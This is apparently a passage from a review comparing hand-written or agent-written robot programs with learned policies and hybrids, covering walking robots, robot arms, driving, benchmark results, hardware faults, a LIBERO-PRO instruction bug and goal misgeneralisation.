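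How much the log helped depended on the agent's tools. An agent that could read the file but not search it scored 23.1%, about the same as having no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. The ability to write and edit files added the last three points. Newer models needed the specialised structure less. With Claude Fable 5, a limit of 2,000 actions and the better of two runs, the log reached 97.4%. Schema, a harness built around simulators, reached 99.0% with up to 3,000 actions and cost more than three times as much. Both models came out after the public games, which may have helped them with any harness.

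An agent can also write parts of the harness during play. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares agents that may revise only their written memory with agents that may also write tools. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra with memory alone cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. It had misread the picture and only elaborated on the mistake in its notes. When it could write tools, it wrote programs to inspect individual pixels within the first few turns, cleared that level in 32 actions and finished all six in 256. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 cleared all eight levels in 104 actions with tools and 271 without.

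## Which channel has worked better on robots and in driving?

Hand-written bots beat trained networks in the 2021 NetHack contest, but learned control had already begun to replace hand-written control on walking robots. Engineers used to derive a walking controller from equations for a simplified body. The linear inverted pendulum, for example, treats the robot as a single mass on top of a weightless leg. Model predictive control uses a simplified model to plan the next short stretch of movement, and replans continually as the robot walks. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) explains that the model must stay simple so that the calculation can finish in real time, which makes the controller cope less well with uncertainty that the model leaves out.

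In the newer approach, reinforcement learning trains a neural network in simulation to maximise a written reward. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) applied this to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its motors were hard to describe with equations, so the team trained a small network on data from the real motors and put it into a simulator that used classical physics for the rest of the body. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The resulting controller beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%, and the same method trained the robot to get up after a fall.

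Humanoid robots have also moved from hand-engineered models to learned policies. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says the pendulum model has "just gone by the wayside". A learned policy now handles balance, coordination and collision avoidance. But the improvement in walking since 2015 can't all be credited to learning, because the motors changed too. Sangbae Kim of MIT says that robots with conventional motors broke whenever a learned policy made a mistake, and that springier electric motors let them survive. The problem also isn't solved, since neither Kuindersma nor Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics would say that their companies' humanoids can reliably handle any staircase or door.

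### The engineering left in a learned walk

Engineers no longer have to prescribe how each joint moves, but they still put a lot of knowledge into the reward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that most methods combine a reward for following a commanded speed with terms for stability, safety, energy use and quality of motion. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) says policies often need more than ten hand-crafted terms, though its own method uses four. Replacing some terms with constraints shortens the list, but engineers then have to tune the constraints.

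*FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot that carries an arm, shows what such a reward looks like. Its main term is

R = exp(−‖c − v‖² ÷ σ²)

where c is the commanded horizontal velocity, v is the actual one and σ is 0.25. A robot that matches the command earns 1 point, one that is off by 0.25 m/s earns 0.37, and one that is off by 0.5 m/s earns 0.02. Other terms penalise rocking, jerky joints and slipping feet. The reward also draws on a rule for foot placement that Marc Raibert developed for hopping robots in the 1980s, which sets the foot further forward the faster the body moves. That rule used to control the leg directly. Here it only shapes the training, and the finished policy can depart from it.

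A poorly chosen reward limits what a walking robot learns, as it limited the driving agents. According to the 2026 review, rewarding a robot for matching a target velocity can prevent it from learning to jump over gaps. Some researchers reward it for reaching a target position instead.

Language models have recently made it practical to test hand-written walking control again. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an hour to write a controller for each of several simulated robots, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. Each of three models had three sessions per task. On the tasks below, a controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the reward of a network trained by reinforcement learning.

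| Simulated robot | Reward of trained network | Best reward of a written controller | Sessions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,532 | 3,450 | 1 of 9 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,701 | 5,265 | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 6,315 | 3 of 9 |

On the humanoid, all the successful controllers were textbook designs. One was SIMBICON, a state machine that steps through target poses and corrects the robot's balance as it goes. On the hopper and the walker, the successful controllers were linear formulas short enough for an engineer to read. The agents found the coefficients by automated search, so these controllers also came from trial and error, as a trained network does.

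The written controllers' lead on two robots is weak evidence against learning, because each network came from a single training run and the humanoid's was trained for only 1.8 million steps. Stricter tests gave mixed results. When the humanoid also had to handle changes such as stronger gravity or a heavier torso, two of nine sessions produced a controller that passed, and a network trained on randomly varied physics failed. The ordinary network passed, but only because Wei and colleagues had limited the test to changes it could handle. Under pushes of 100 newtons, a network trained with pushes, noise and delays succeeded in 95% of runs, while none of the nine sessions produced a controller that passed. Wei and colleagues add that their tasks don't represent how engineers control deployed legged robots.

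### Programs and demonstrations on familiar tasks

For robot arms, the main competing approaches are policies trained on demonstrations and programs that call primitives. Li and colleagues collected published comparisons of the two. Language models wrote most of the programs, usually using primitives that people had made, so the comparisons are better evidence of how well explicit steps work at run time than of how well people write them.

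In the table below, the robot handles tasks and objects like those in the demonstrations or practice runs. The third row comes from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth from *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026).

| Test | Program | Policy trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
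| GemBench, training tasks with objects in new places | 68.7% (3D-LOTUS++) | 94.3% (3D-LOTUS) |
| Eight tasks from LIBERO | 52.4% (RoboPro) | 65.0% (OpenVLA) |
| All 40 tasks in LIBERO's four main suites | 98.5% (RAX) | 98.8% (VPP2) |
| Push-T | 97.2% | 62.5% |

3D-LOTUS maps what the robot sees directly to motion. In 3D-LOTUS++, a language model first breaks the task into calls to six primitives, another model finds the objects, and a modified version of the motion policy carries out each step. On tasks 3D-LOTUS was trained on, the extra stages add little and each can introduce errors. This probably explains much of the 26-point gap, though the change to the motion policy may also have contributed. The comparison in the second row is less fair, because OpenVLA had trained on demonstrations, while RoboPro wrote its code without training on the tasks.

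In RAX, the system that Huang and colleagues built, a coding agent had up to 20 episodes on each LIBERO task to try things, inspect the results and revise its program. The finished program then ran without the agent. The agent had seen three images of the completed task but no demonstrated actions, while the policies it was compared with had 50 demonstrations per task. The 0.3-point difference in the table means little, since VPP2's figure comes from ten starting positions per task and RAX's from 50.

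On seven tasks from RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, RAX averaged 78.3% and the best trained policy 24.9%. Part of that lead comes from better sensing. RAX has depth cameras, whereas standard VLAs work from colour images alone. Huang and colleagues removed the depth data on three of the tasks:

| Task | RAX with depth | RAX without depth | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make toast | 31.7% | 7.8% | 38.0% |
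| Hang mugs | 36.9% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Sweep blocks | 53.3% | 33.3% | 8.0% |

Without depth, RAX fell behind the best policy on two of the three. These runs used 16 or 32 practice episodes. With depth, RAX's scores rose further at 64 episodes, so more practice might have narrowed the gap.

Push-T is a simulated puzzle in which a single point of contact pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. An attempt succeeds if the block covers at least 95% of the target. Researchers have long used the task to demonstrate imitation learning, because people push the block in many different ways. Xie, Chen and Goldberg had a coding agent write a controller based on geometry. A push through the block's centre of mass mostly slides it, and a push off to one side also turns it. The controller picks the push that should most reduce the remaining error, makes it, and checks the block's position again.

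The program beat a released version of Diffusion Policy that had learned from 200 human demonstrations. That policy covered 87.4% of the target on average, so many of its failures were near misses. The program had some help, because it recognised the block by the simulator's known colours and the agent had studied the simulator while writing the program. Xie and colleagues warn that agents can come to rely on simulator details that don't hold on a real robot.

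Programs have also done well on real robot arms. In Li and colleagues' AMP1, a language model controls an arm by writing Python as it goes, with no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, compared with 49 for a model trained to predict both video and actions and 30 for the VLA π0.5. Only AMP1 could recover from robot errors during these trials, but it still succeeded in 94 without that feature. On nine simulated household tasks for a humanoid, however, programs written by coding agents did worse than a fine-tuned VLA.

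The choice of baseline affects how large these leads look. On one benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, published averages for π0.5 differ (11%, 32% and 50%, for example) because the studies used different trained versions and averaged over different sets of tasks. The program systems vary as much, since some write code on the spot and others practise for dozens of episodes first.

### Tasks that depend on touch

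Programs have had most trouble where a robot must control force or handle something without a fixed shape. In 2025, Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model that wrote code without practising first, failed every time it tried to fold a dress on a real two-armed robot. A program needs some description of the cloth to decide where to pull, but a demonstration can show the pull without one. The laundry-folding models described earlier learned from human demonstrations.

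Stronger language models have removed some of the difficulty. Li and colleagues report that the coding system ASPIRE fitted a nut onto a peg in 9% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, 98% with Opus 5 and 100% with Opus 5.5. The robot's functions, the starting positions and the test procedure were the same for all three models.

Better sensing helps too. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write programs for a real robot arm with a force sensor in its wrist. They compared these with programs the same model wrote without access to the force readings. In both cases, the model could test and revise its programs on the robot in up to 20 attempts before ten final trials.

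| Task | Without force readings | With force readings |
|---|---|---|
| Open a transparent drawer | 4 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |
| Turn a door handle | 1 of 10 trials | 10 of 10 trials |
| Wipe a line off a standing vase | 73% of the line removed | 99% |
| Peel a strip from a hand-held cucumber | 37% of the strip peeled | 81% |

For the drawer and the door, the program first touches the surface gently and uses the point of contact to correct the camera's estimate. This cut the average position error of the grasp on the door handle from 65 mm to 20 mm, and the angle error from 56 degrees to less than one. For wiping and peeling, the program adjusts the arm's movement using live force readings. The agent could also use the records to find faults. When a strip of cucumber skin had gaps where the force had dropped, the agent added a rule that the blade must wait for contact before moving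 on.

Tan and colleagues did not test a policy trained on demonstrations, so their results show that force readings are valuable, but not that programs work better than learning. Demonstrations also often omit force. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that videos and recordings of people controlling robots lack many of the signals needed for intelligent force control. For more than 40 years, classical engineering has had a way to control force by making the arm behave as though a spring and a shock absorber were attached to it. For a robot writing on a whiteboard, an engineer can make the imaginary spring soft toward the board and stiff along its surface, so that the marker writes precisely without being crushed. But this method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task.

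### Programs that call learned skills

A hybrid system can combine a hand-written program with a VLA, a learned policy that handles the difficult physical contact. The program keeps the list of steps and records which are done, providing the memory that many VLAs lack. It calculates the arm's path through empty space and moves the arm, then calls the VLA with a short instruction, such as "grasp the handle", and a condition for stopping.

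The benefit depends on how much a task needs that memory. In HyMeS, another system that Li and colleagues discuss, a program steers a VLA through tasks in which the right action depends on earlier events. HyMeS raised success from 41.3% to 60.1% in simulation and from 25.7% to 57.1% on a real arm. On the short, standard LIBERO tasks, a hybrid called Harness VLA reached 96.0%, compared with 97.0% for a VLA alone.

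### Why skills fail at the handover

Calling one skill after another becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because failure rates compound along the chain, as they do with primitives. Real chains can do even worse than compounding alone would predict. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a VLA's picking skill succeeded in 96.5% of isolated trials, but ten chained tasks completed only 19.5% of their planned steps on average.

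The demonstrations for a skill usually start from a tidy position, with the gripper upright and the object in view. When skills are chained, each one starts wherever the previous one stopped. If the robot has just opened a drawer, its wrist may still be twisted, and the next skill may have no demonstrations that start that way. This resembles the compounding error of a cloned driving policy, except that the robot enters an unfamiliar state all at once instead of drifting into it.

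A skill can also succeed in a way that makes the next one impossible. For example, a robot may pick up a jar with a grip that leaves no room to put it on a low shelf. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites a test of nine grasping policies that all completed the first subtask about 95% of the time, but whose success on the next ranged from 0% to 78%. In another experiment it cites, handovers cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%, and thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

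In the terms of Sutton, Precup and Singh's options, the call to a VLA has a policy and a termination condition but no initiation set. BATON, the hybrid that Xu and colleagues built, adds conditions for starting. It writes them in ordinary language, and a checking agent compares them with what the robot sees. It handles three kinds of transition:

| Transition | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
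| From program to VLA | The scene is ready for the skill | The drawer handle is between the gripper's fingers |
| From one subtask to the next | The previous subtask has left a usable starting position | The wrist is no longer twisted from opening the last drawer |
| From a later subtask back to the current one | The current subtask must end in a form the later one can use | The grip leaves the handle within reach for closing the drawer |

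If a starting condition fails, the program restores the scene before it calls the next skill.

BATON also practises subtasks separately. Suppose a task has six subtasks, each of which takes three attempts on average to succeed. If every attempt at the whole task starts from the beginning, a first complete success takes about 3⁶ = 729 attempts. Practising the subtasks one at a time takes about 3 × 6 = 18, plus some attempts at joining them. The figure of 729 is too high for an agent that learns something from each failure, but failures of the whole task are hard to learn from because they don't show which subtask went wrong.

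Xu and colleagues tested BATON on 26 simulated kitchen tasks with three to nine stages each. They compared it mainly with Harness VLA, which had the same VLA, language model, stored skills and limit of 20 practice episodes per task.

| Method | Tasks completed | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Harness VLA | 23.1% | 37.9% |
| BATON | 63.5% | 82.9% |

Because the two hybrids share so many parts, this is good evidence for the way BATON practises and checks its transitions. As one would expect, the gain was largest on tasks with hidden objects, which involve opening and closing drawers and microwaves. Harness VLA completed none of these and BATON completed half. On tasks whose steps depend little on one another, Harness VLA scored 75.0% and BATON 87.5%. Removing any one of the three kinds of condition cut BATON's success rate by about 39% on average, but it still scored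 well above Harness VLA, so separate practice and the two remaining conditions account for a good part of the improvement.

On a real robot arm, BATON completed 47.5% of 40 attempts at the fairly simple task of putting two objects on a plate, compared with 27.5% for Harness VLA and 7.5% for π0.5.

### Four ways to control a cheap arm

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared a VLA, two ways of using a language model, and a hybrid on the same 60 simulated episodes. The robot is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. It must put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, or move one in a given direction. The VLA, Galaxea 0.5, had trained on 3,629 demonstrations from the simulator. The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had no training for these tasks.

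| Method | Easy episodes (of 30) | Hard episodes (of 30) | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model commands each movement | not reported | not reported | 21 |
| VLA alone | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Language model writes code | not reported | not reported | 40 |
| Language model writes code and the VLA grasps | 28 | 23 | 51 |

A language model that commanded each movement could handle some of the spatial tasks but was poor at grasping. It put the object in the bin in only one of 12 single-object episodes. Code for locating objects and calculating joint angles made grasping possible, and the VLA made it reliable.

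The overall totals exaggerate the VLA's weakness. Hickok chose the hard episodes from those on which nine learned policies had done worst, so the VLA was bound to score low on them. On the easy episodes, it did as well as the hybrid. On the full benchmark of 916 episodes, which avoids this selection, the hybrid scored 83.2% and the VLA 60.8%. Two thirds of the benchmark score comes from objects absent from the demonstrations, which gives the hybrid an advantage unrelated to skill at familiar tasks. But even with familiar objects, the VLA placed one object next to another in only 71% of episodes and between two others in 63%.

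The hybrid's margin shrank on a real arm, where it succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes and the VLA in 24, a difference that could be chance. The hybrid was also slower, with a median of 197 seconds per episode against the VLA's 38. With the same software and VLA, it succeeded in 33 to 51 of the 60 simulated episodes, depending on which of four language models it used.

### Rules and imitation in simulated traffic

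In driving, PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules, set the standard on nuPlan, the simulator built from recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The planner follows the centre line of the lane and combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 candidate plans. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research, sets the acceleration in each plan from the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. The planner simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best one.

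PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in recorded traffic and 92 in traffic that reacts to the car, well ahead of the imitation-based planners in the study. Dauner and colleagues attribute the gap to how imitation is scored, which is by how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path. They trained a small network that received the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion but no information about other vehicles. It scored 86 at predicting the human's path, better than any other planner they tested, but when it had to drive, it scored only 50 in recorded traffic and 54 in reactive traffic. A car usually continues along its lane at about the same speed, so a network can predict human driving well without learning when to brake for someone.

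PDM-Closed also has advantages a real car would lack. The simulator gives it the exact positions of other vehicles, and the planner's rules for choosing a plan closely follow the benchmark's scoring. A learned planner trained on the score, as one version of CaRL was, can gain a similar advantage.

### Cars on public roads

Companies with cars on the road say they use more learning than PDM-Closed does, but they disagree about how much explicit structure to keep around it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that the company's system uses a single neural network to turn camera images and other sensor data into steering and acceleration. He argued mainly that human judgments are hard to write down. For example, a driver may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle if the road ahead is clear. A programmer would have to decide in advance how bad the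 puddle is compared with briefly driving on the wrong side of the road, whereas recordings of people driving contain many such decisions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) also describes a large model trained end to end. But Waymo keeps explicit descriptions of objects and road layout alongside the network's internal signals, and a separate layer on the car checks the paths the model proposes. This layer serves a similar purpose to the shields and barrier filters on robots.

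Neither account includes a test with the rules or the learning removed. The companies' road records can't replace such a test, because their cars use different sensors and drive under different conditions. In 2025 Waymo carried passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, while the system in Tesla owners' cars still required a person to supervise it.

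## Which channel holds up when conditions change?

Simulated robot arms allow a cleaner test than road records because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. They can set a new goal, use new positions, introduce new objects or words, or alter the hardware and sensors. Programs and trained policies both rely on assumptions about all four, usually unwritten.

| What changes | What a program assumes | What a policy trained on demonstrations assumes |
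|---|---|---|
| The goal | The steps and the test for success still fit the task | The instruction asks for something close to a demonstrated task |
| Positions | The camera can find the object, and the programmed grasp can reach it | Objects lie roughly where they lay in the demonstrations |
| Objects or wording | The detector knows the name, and the grasp suits the shape | The new object or phrase resembles ones from training |
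| Hardware or sensors | The stored camera position and the arm's reported position are correct | The picture looks familiar, and each command moves the arm as before |

Training on rewards or preference comparisons adds the assumption that whatever went with high reward in training is still what people want.

A frozen program can still respond to change. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), which tests programs on eight real manipulation tasks, explains that the decision rules stay fixed while new observations change the values they compute. A program that locates a mug before each move can adjust if the mug is moved. But it has no rule for a case its author didn't foresee. A driving planner with special rules for known dangers likewise has no special rule for a new one.

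### When someone moves the camera

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared programs and a VLA under the same hardware faults. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 had an hour per task to write programs for the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household jobs for a robot arm. An Opus agent also fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on these tasks, with the same total development time. The team then froze the programs and the VLA and tested both on tasks where only the robot's hardware had changed.

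The faults come from *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which defines eleven kinds at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues used ten of the kinds at the middle level, leaving out changes to the control rate, which their software for running programs cannot apply.

| Fault | Success of the programs |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Scene camera twisted in place | 7.0% |
| Scene camera moved | 8.7% |
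| Scene camera with a different lens | 11.3% |
| Noise in the hand position that the arm reports | 73.7% |
| Table raised or lowered | 88.2% |
| Robot's base shifted | 92.1% |
| Commands carried out too strongly or too weakly | 93.4% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 94.2% |
| Wrist camera knocked out of place | 95.3% |
| Commands carried out in a rotated direction | 95.6% |

The programs' success rate averaged 9% under the three scene-camera faults and 90% under the other seven. The VLA did better than the programs under the scene-camera faults, at 69%, but worse under the other seven, at about 79%, a figure calculated from its 75.7% average over all ten.

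The cause is a camera position that the programs take for granted. A program outlines an object in the scene camera's picture, uses the depth reading to get the object's position relative to the camera, p_cam, and converts this into a position in the room:

p_world = R · p_cam + t

Here t is the camera's position and the matrix R describes the direction it points. If someone twists the camera by 10 degrees, R is wrong by 10 degrees, and an object 1 m away appears about 17 cm from where it really is. The gripper then closes on nothing. Taking another picture doesn't help, because the program converts every new picture with the same wrong R. The program never checks R or t, and the language model that wrote it is no longer running.

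Looking again after each movement does correct most of the other faults. If the arm carries out only 80% of each commanded movement and starts 30 cm from a mug, it stops 6 cm short the first time, 1.2 cm short after a second look, and about 2 mm short after a third.

Noise in the reported hand position is harder to correct, because the program uses that position to calculate how far to move. At the three highest levels of noise, the programs succeeded in 73%, 37% and 4% of validation episodes. The eight VLAs that Cui and colleagues tested on all the tasks had a success rate of 93.1% at the middle level, against 93.2% without the fault. One of them did as well as before on ten tasks even when the team completely corrupted the reported position. Cui and colleagues infer that these models use images to locate the arm.

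### Robustness that depends on training

A VLA can depend on a familiar camera view even though it stores no camera position. In Cui and colleagues' tests, moving the scene camera did more harm than any other fault, cutting the eight VLAs' average success from 93% to 45% at the middle of five levels. Averaged over all five levels, π0.5 succeeded in 74% of episodes with the camera moved, and the weakest model, NORA, in 12%. A knocked wrist camera reduced π0.5's success to 67%, whereas the programs stayed at about 97% even at the highest level.

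Varied training helped only against the kinds of change it contained. OFT-Plus, a version of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, succeeded 79% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 59% for the original. On faults that the extra training did not cover, it stayed within two percentage points of the original. A VLA's design also matters. X-VLA outputs the position its hand should reach instead of the next small movement, and it lost less than one point when the direction of its commands was rotated. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error. But with the camera moved, X-VLA succeeded only 30% of the time.

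LIBERO-Plus covers a wider range of changes. Its 10,030 altered tasks vary camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects (*WAMotor*, 2026). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent VLA, ABot-M0, succeeded in 80.0% of them without extra training, compared with 96.8% of the standard tasks. It succeeded in 83.9% of the tasks with reworded instructions. The wording scores need some care because *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's software sometimes adds stray labels to the instruction or passes on text meant for the language model that rewrites it.

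A program's author can also repair it. When Opus had an hour to practise on each of 18 tasks with a hardware fault, its programs reached 97.0%, although nobody told it what the fault was. The repairs were specific to the fault. Wang and colleagues found that, under other faults, the repaired programs did only about two points better than programs Opus had written before encountering any fault.

Another remedy is to keep the language model running. On a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose each command from fresh observations and 41% when its frozen programs ran without it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way (66% and 70%), because even in live control it issued almost all its commands through scripts. The live scores come from only five scenes per task.

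### Demonstrations made by programs

In *SEAR*, the agent wrote a program for each task, ran it many times, and trained the VLA on the recordings rather than on human demonstrations. The comparison is therefore between behaviour stored as code and behaviour stored as network weights. It provides no direct evidence about human demonstrations, which contain habits and hesitations that a program's runs lack.

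The VLA did well where such recordings were plentiful. On LIBERO, it scored 94.0% and the programs scored 94.4%. On RoboLab, a harder set of 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, it scored 47.2% and the programs scored 68.0%. RoboLab's simulator is slow, so an hour of work produced about a seventh as many demonstrations as on LIBERO. The VLA succeeded in 20.8% of episodes on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations, and in 94.0% on tasks with 300 or more.

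These two figures overstate the effect of the number of demonstrations. A program that usually fails produces few successful recordings, so the tasks with few demonstrations are also the hard ones. Better evidence comes from the second half of the agents' sessions, when those that collected more data gained about four times as much as those that retrained on the data they had. The programs also set a rough ceiling on the VLA's performance. Across 305 tasks, the VLA beat the program that produced its demonstrations on 15, tied on 164 and did worse on 126.

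The VLA did better with unseen instructions. In a separate test, an agent practised in simulated scenes before learning which tasks it would face, then trained a VLA on the recordings it had collected, 95% of which had a unique instruction. The VLA succeeded in 42.6% of episodes on LIBERO tasks it had not seen. An agent that practised in the same way and wrote programs after reading the instruction succeeded in 41.7%.

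### A test that gave the wrong instruction

In *SEAR*'s test the VLA received the new instruction, but in an influential earlier test, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), it did not. *LIBERO-PRO* altered LIBERO's tasks by changing the objects' look or position, the wording, the background or the goal. VLAs that succeeded in over 90% of standard episodes scored close to zero when the goal changed, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised movements instead of understanding the task. *QuoVLA* (2026) contrasts *LIBERO-PRO* with LIBERO-Plus, which changes only details that should not matter to the task.

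LIBERO keeps each task in a file whose name spells out the instruction. The files for changed goals had new contents but kept their old names, and the evaluation software took the instruction from the name. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, the policy received "turn on the stove" but the checker required the stove to be off, so a robot that obeyed the instruction would fail. The benchmark's formal definition has the same mismatch, because a changed task consists of the old instruction, the old scene and a new test for success.

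Chen and colleagues reported the fault in September 2026, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDuo*, described it independently a month later. They ran two VLAs with the correct instruction:

| Tasks with a changed goal | π0.5, old instruction | π0.5, correct instruction | X-VLA, correct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.0% | 60.6% | 18.0% |
| Different objects | 1.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
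| Different goals in one scene | 0.0% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Long tasks | 1.0% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The first column comes from Zhou and colleagues' runs with a differently trained version of π0.5, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Chen and colleagues tested a single model before and after their fixes. Its success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on the spatial tasks and from 0.0% to 10.6% on the object tasks. On tasks with changed positions, where the old instruction was still correct, the model gained only two to five percentage points.

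The correction removes the headline result, but it doesn't show that VLAs are robust. X-VLA did badly even with the correct instruction, and π0.5 failed most of the tasks outside the spatial group. More varied training helped π0.5 on long tasks, and it succeeded in 49.8% of those after training on 90 further LIBERO tasks.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' other observations don't depend on the faulty instruction. When they replaced the sentence with random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty spot. Moving an object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator reduced the success rates of two of their three models to zero.

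Later papers have reused the faulty scores. *RoboAuto* (2026) compares its programs with π0.5 figures copied from the original paper. Pigey, an agent that directs frozen VLAs, reportedly raised success on LIBERO-PRO from 12.8% to 53.3%. The 12.8% equals the average of six published π0.5 scores, three of them for changed goals. When given the correct instruction, *RoboDuo*'s version of π0.5 averages 38.8% on the same six groups of tasks. Measured from 38.8%, Pigey's gain would be about 15 points instead of 40.

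### The right skill for the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a policy keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue an unintended goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

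The reward was correct at every step of training, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no evidence of which goal was intended. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the levels made the failure much less common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) extends this approach by finding and training on the levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were more likely to learn the intended goal than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though not in every case.

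The robot that ignored random letters shows a similar fault. If the arrangement of a scene already identifies the task during training, a cloned policy can learn to choose its movements from the image and ignore the instruction. The near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO are different because a policy that carries out the old instruction is following the instruction it was given in the test.

Some of the failures that remain when the instruction is correct seem to come from skills the model has but does not use. In *RoboDuo*, π0.5 first attempts the whole task. If a checking model classifies the attempt as a failure, a program breaks the remaining work into short instructions, such as "grasp the black bowl", for a second VLA trained on short clips of existing demonstrations. This raised success on the object tasks with changed goals from 25.2% to 55.8%. The necessary grasps were already in the data,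 but part of the gain probably came from extra attempts, because the program can try each step up to three times. Where X-VLA had scored zero, the same method never raised success above 0.4%, which suggests that it can make better use of an existing skill but cannot supply a missing one.

Programs can also pursue the wrong goal if the instruction leaves the goal unclear. In *Encore*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for ten tasks for a two-armed robot, with instructions such as "build a tower" that did not specify the structure. Without demonstrations, the programs failed in all 450 test episodes. On four tasks, the agent had worked out how to handle the objects but didn't know what to build. With three demonstrations to study, it worked out the required result from the pictures without training a policy, and its programs succeeded in 95 episodes.

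### Programs written for the changed task

On LIBERO-PRO, Kang and colleagues' programs succeeded in 96.3% of 3,000 episodes with changed positions or goals, and in 95.7% of those with changed goals. The agent studied recordings of related tasks, none of which showed the new goal, and combined parts of them. Without recordings, it still succeeded in 94.9% of episodes overall, so most of the success came from writing, running and repairing the program.

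The recordings mattered more in particular cases. One changed task was to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. Without recordings, the agent tried 33 versions of its program and decided the handle was impossible to grip. With recordings of someone opening the middle drawer, it noticed that the hand tilted and pulled downwards as well as outwards, and its program opened the bottom drawer in all 50 episodes. On another task, the agent with recordings gave up on lifting a plate after 11 versions, while the agent without them kept trying and succeeded in all 50 episodes.

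The hybrid Harness VLA also did well on the benchmark, scoring 82.4%. *Harness VLA* (2026) reports that the VLA it calls scores 50.0% on its own. That VLA is a version of π0.5 trained differently from *RoboDuo*'s version, which averaged 32%. The old instruction helps explain why the original published average was only 11%.

It would be wrong to read 96% against 32% as the advantage of programs over learned policies. Kang and colleagues' agent wrote a new program for every changed task and tested it from 15 starting states before the final trials. The VLA went into the same kind of task with no practice at all. *SEAR* gave programs and a VLA more equal treatment:

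| Test | Programs | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO tasks from new starting states | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| The same tasks with the scene camera altered | 9% | 69% |
| The same tasks with another hardware fault | 90% | about 79% |
| LIBERO-PRO's changes, with no further practice | 47.7% | 44.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO's changes, after practice on them | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| New LIBERO tasks, after practice without instructions | 41.7% | 42.6% |
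| New LIBERO-PRO tasks, after practice without instructions | 24.9% | 43.6% |
| New tasks in a different simulator, after practice without instructions | 28.7% | 10.2% |

### Do programs adapt to tasks and learned policies to the senses?

Programs may adapt better to new task structure, but learned policies have the advantage under only some kinds of sensory variation. They cope better with scene-camera faults and noise in the reported hand position, but wrist-camera faults hurt π0.5 badly and hardly affected the programs. The advantage also depends on the VLA's training data. When Wang and colleagues repeated the hardware tests with a VLA trained on LIBERO-PRO instead of LIBERO, it averaged 45.3% over the ten faults, compared with 65.3% for the programs.

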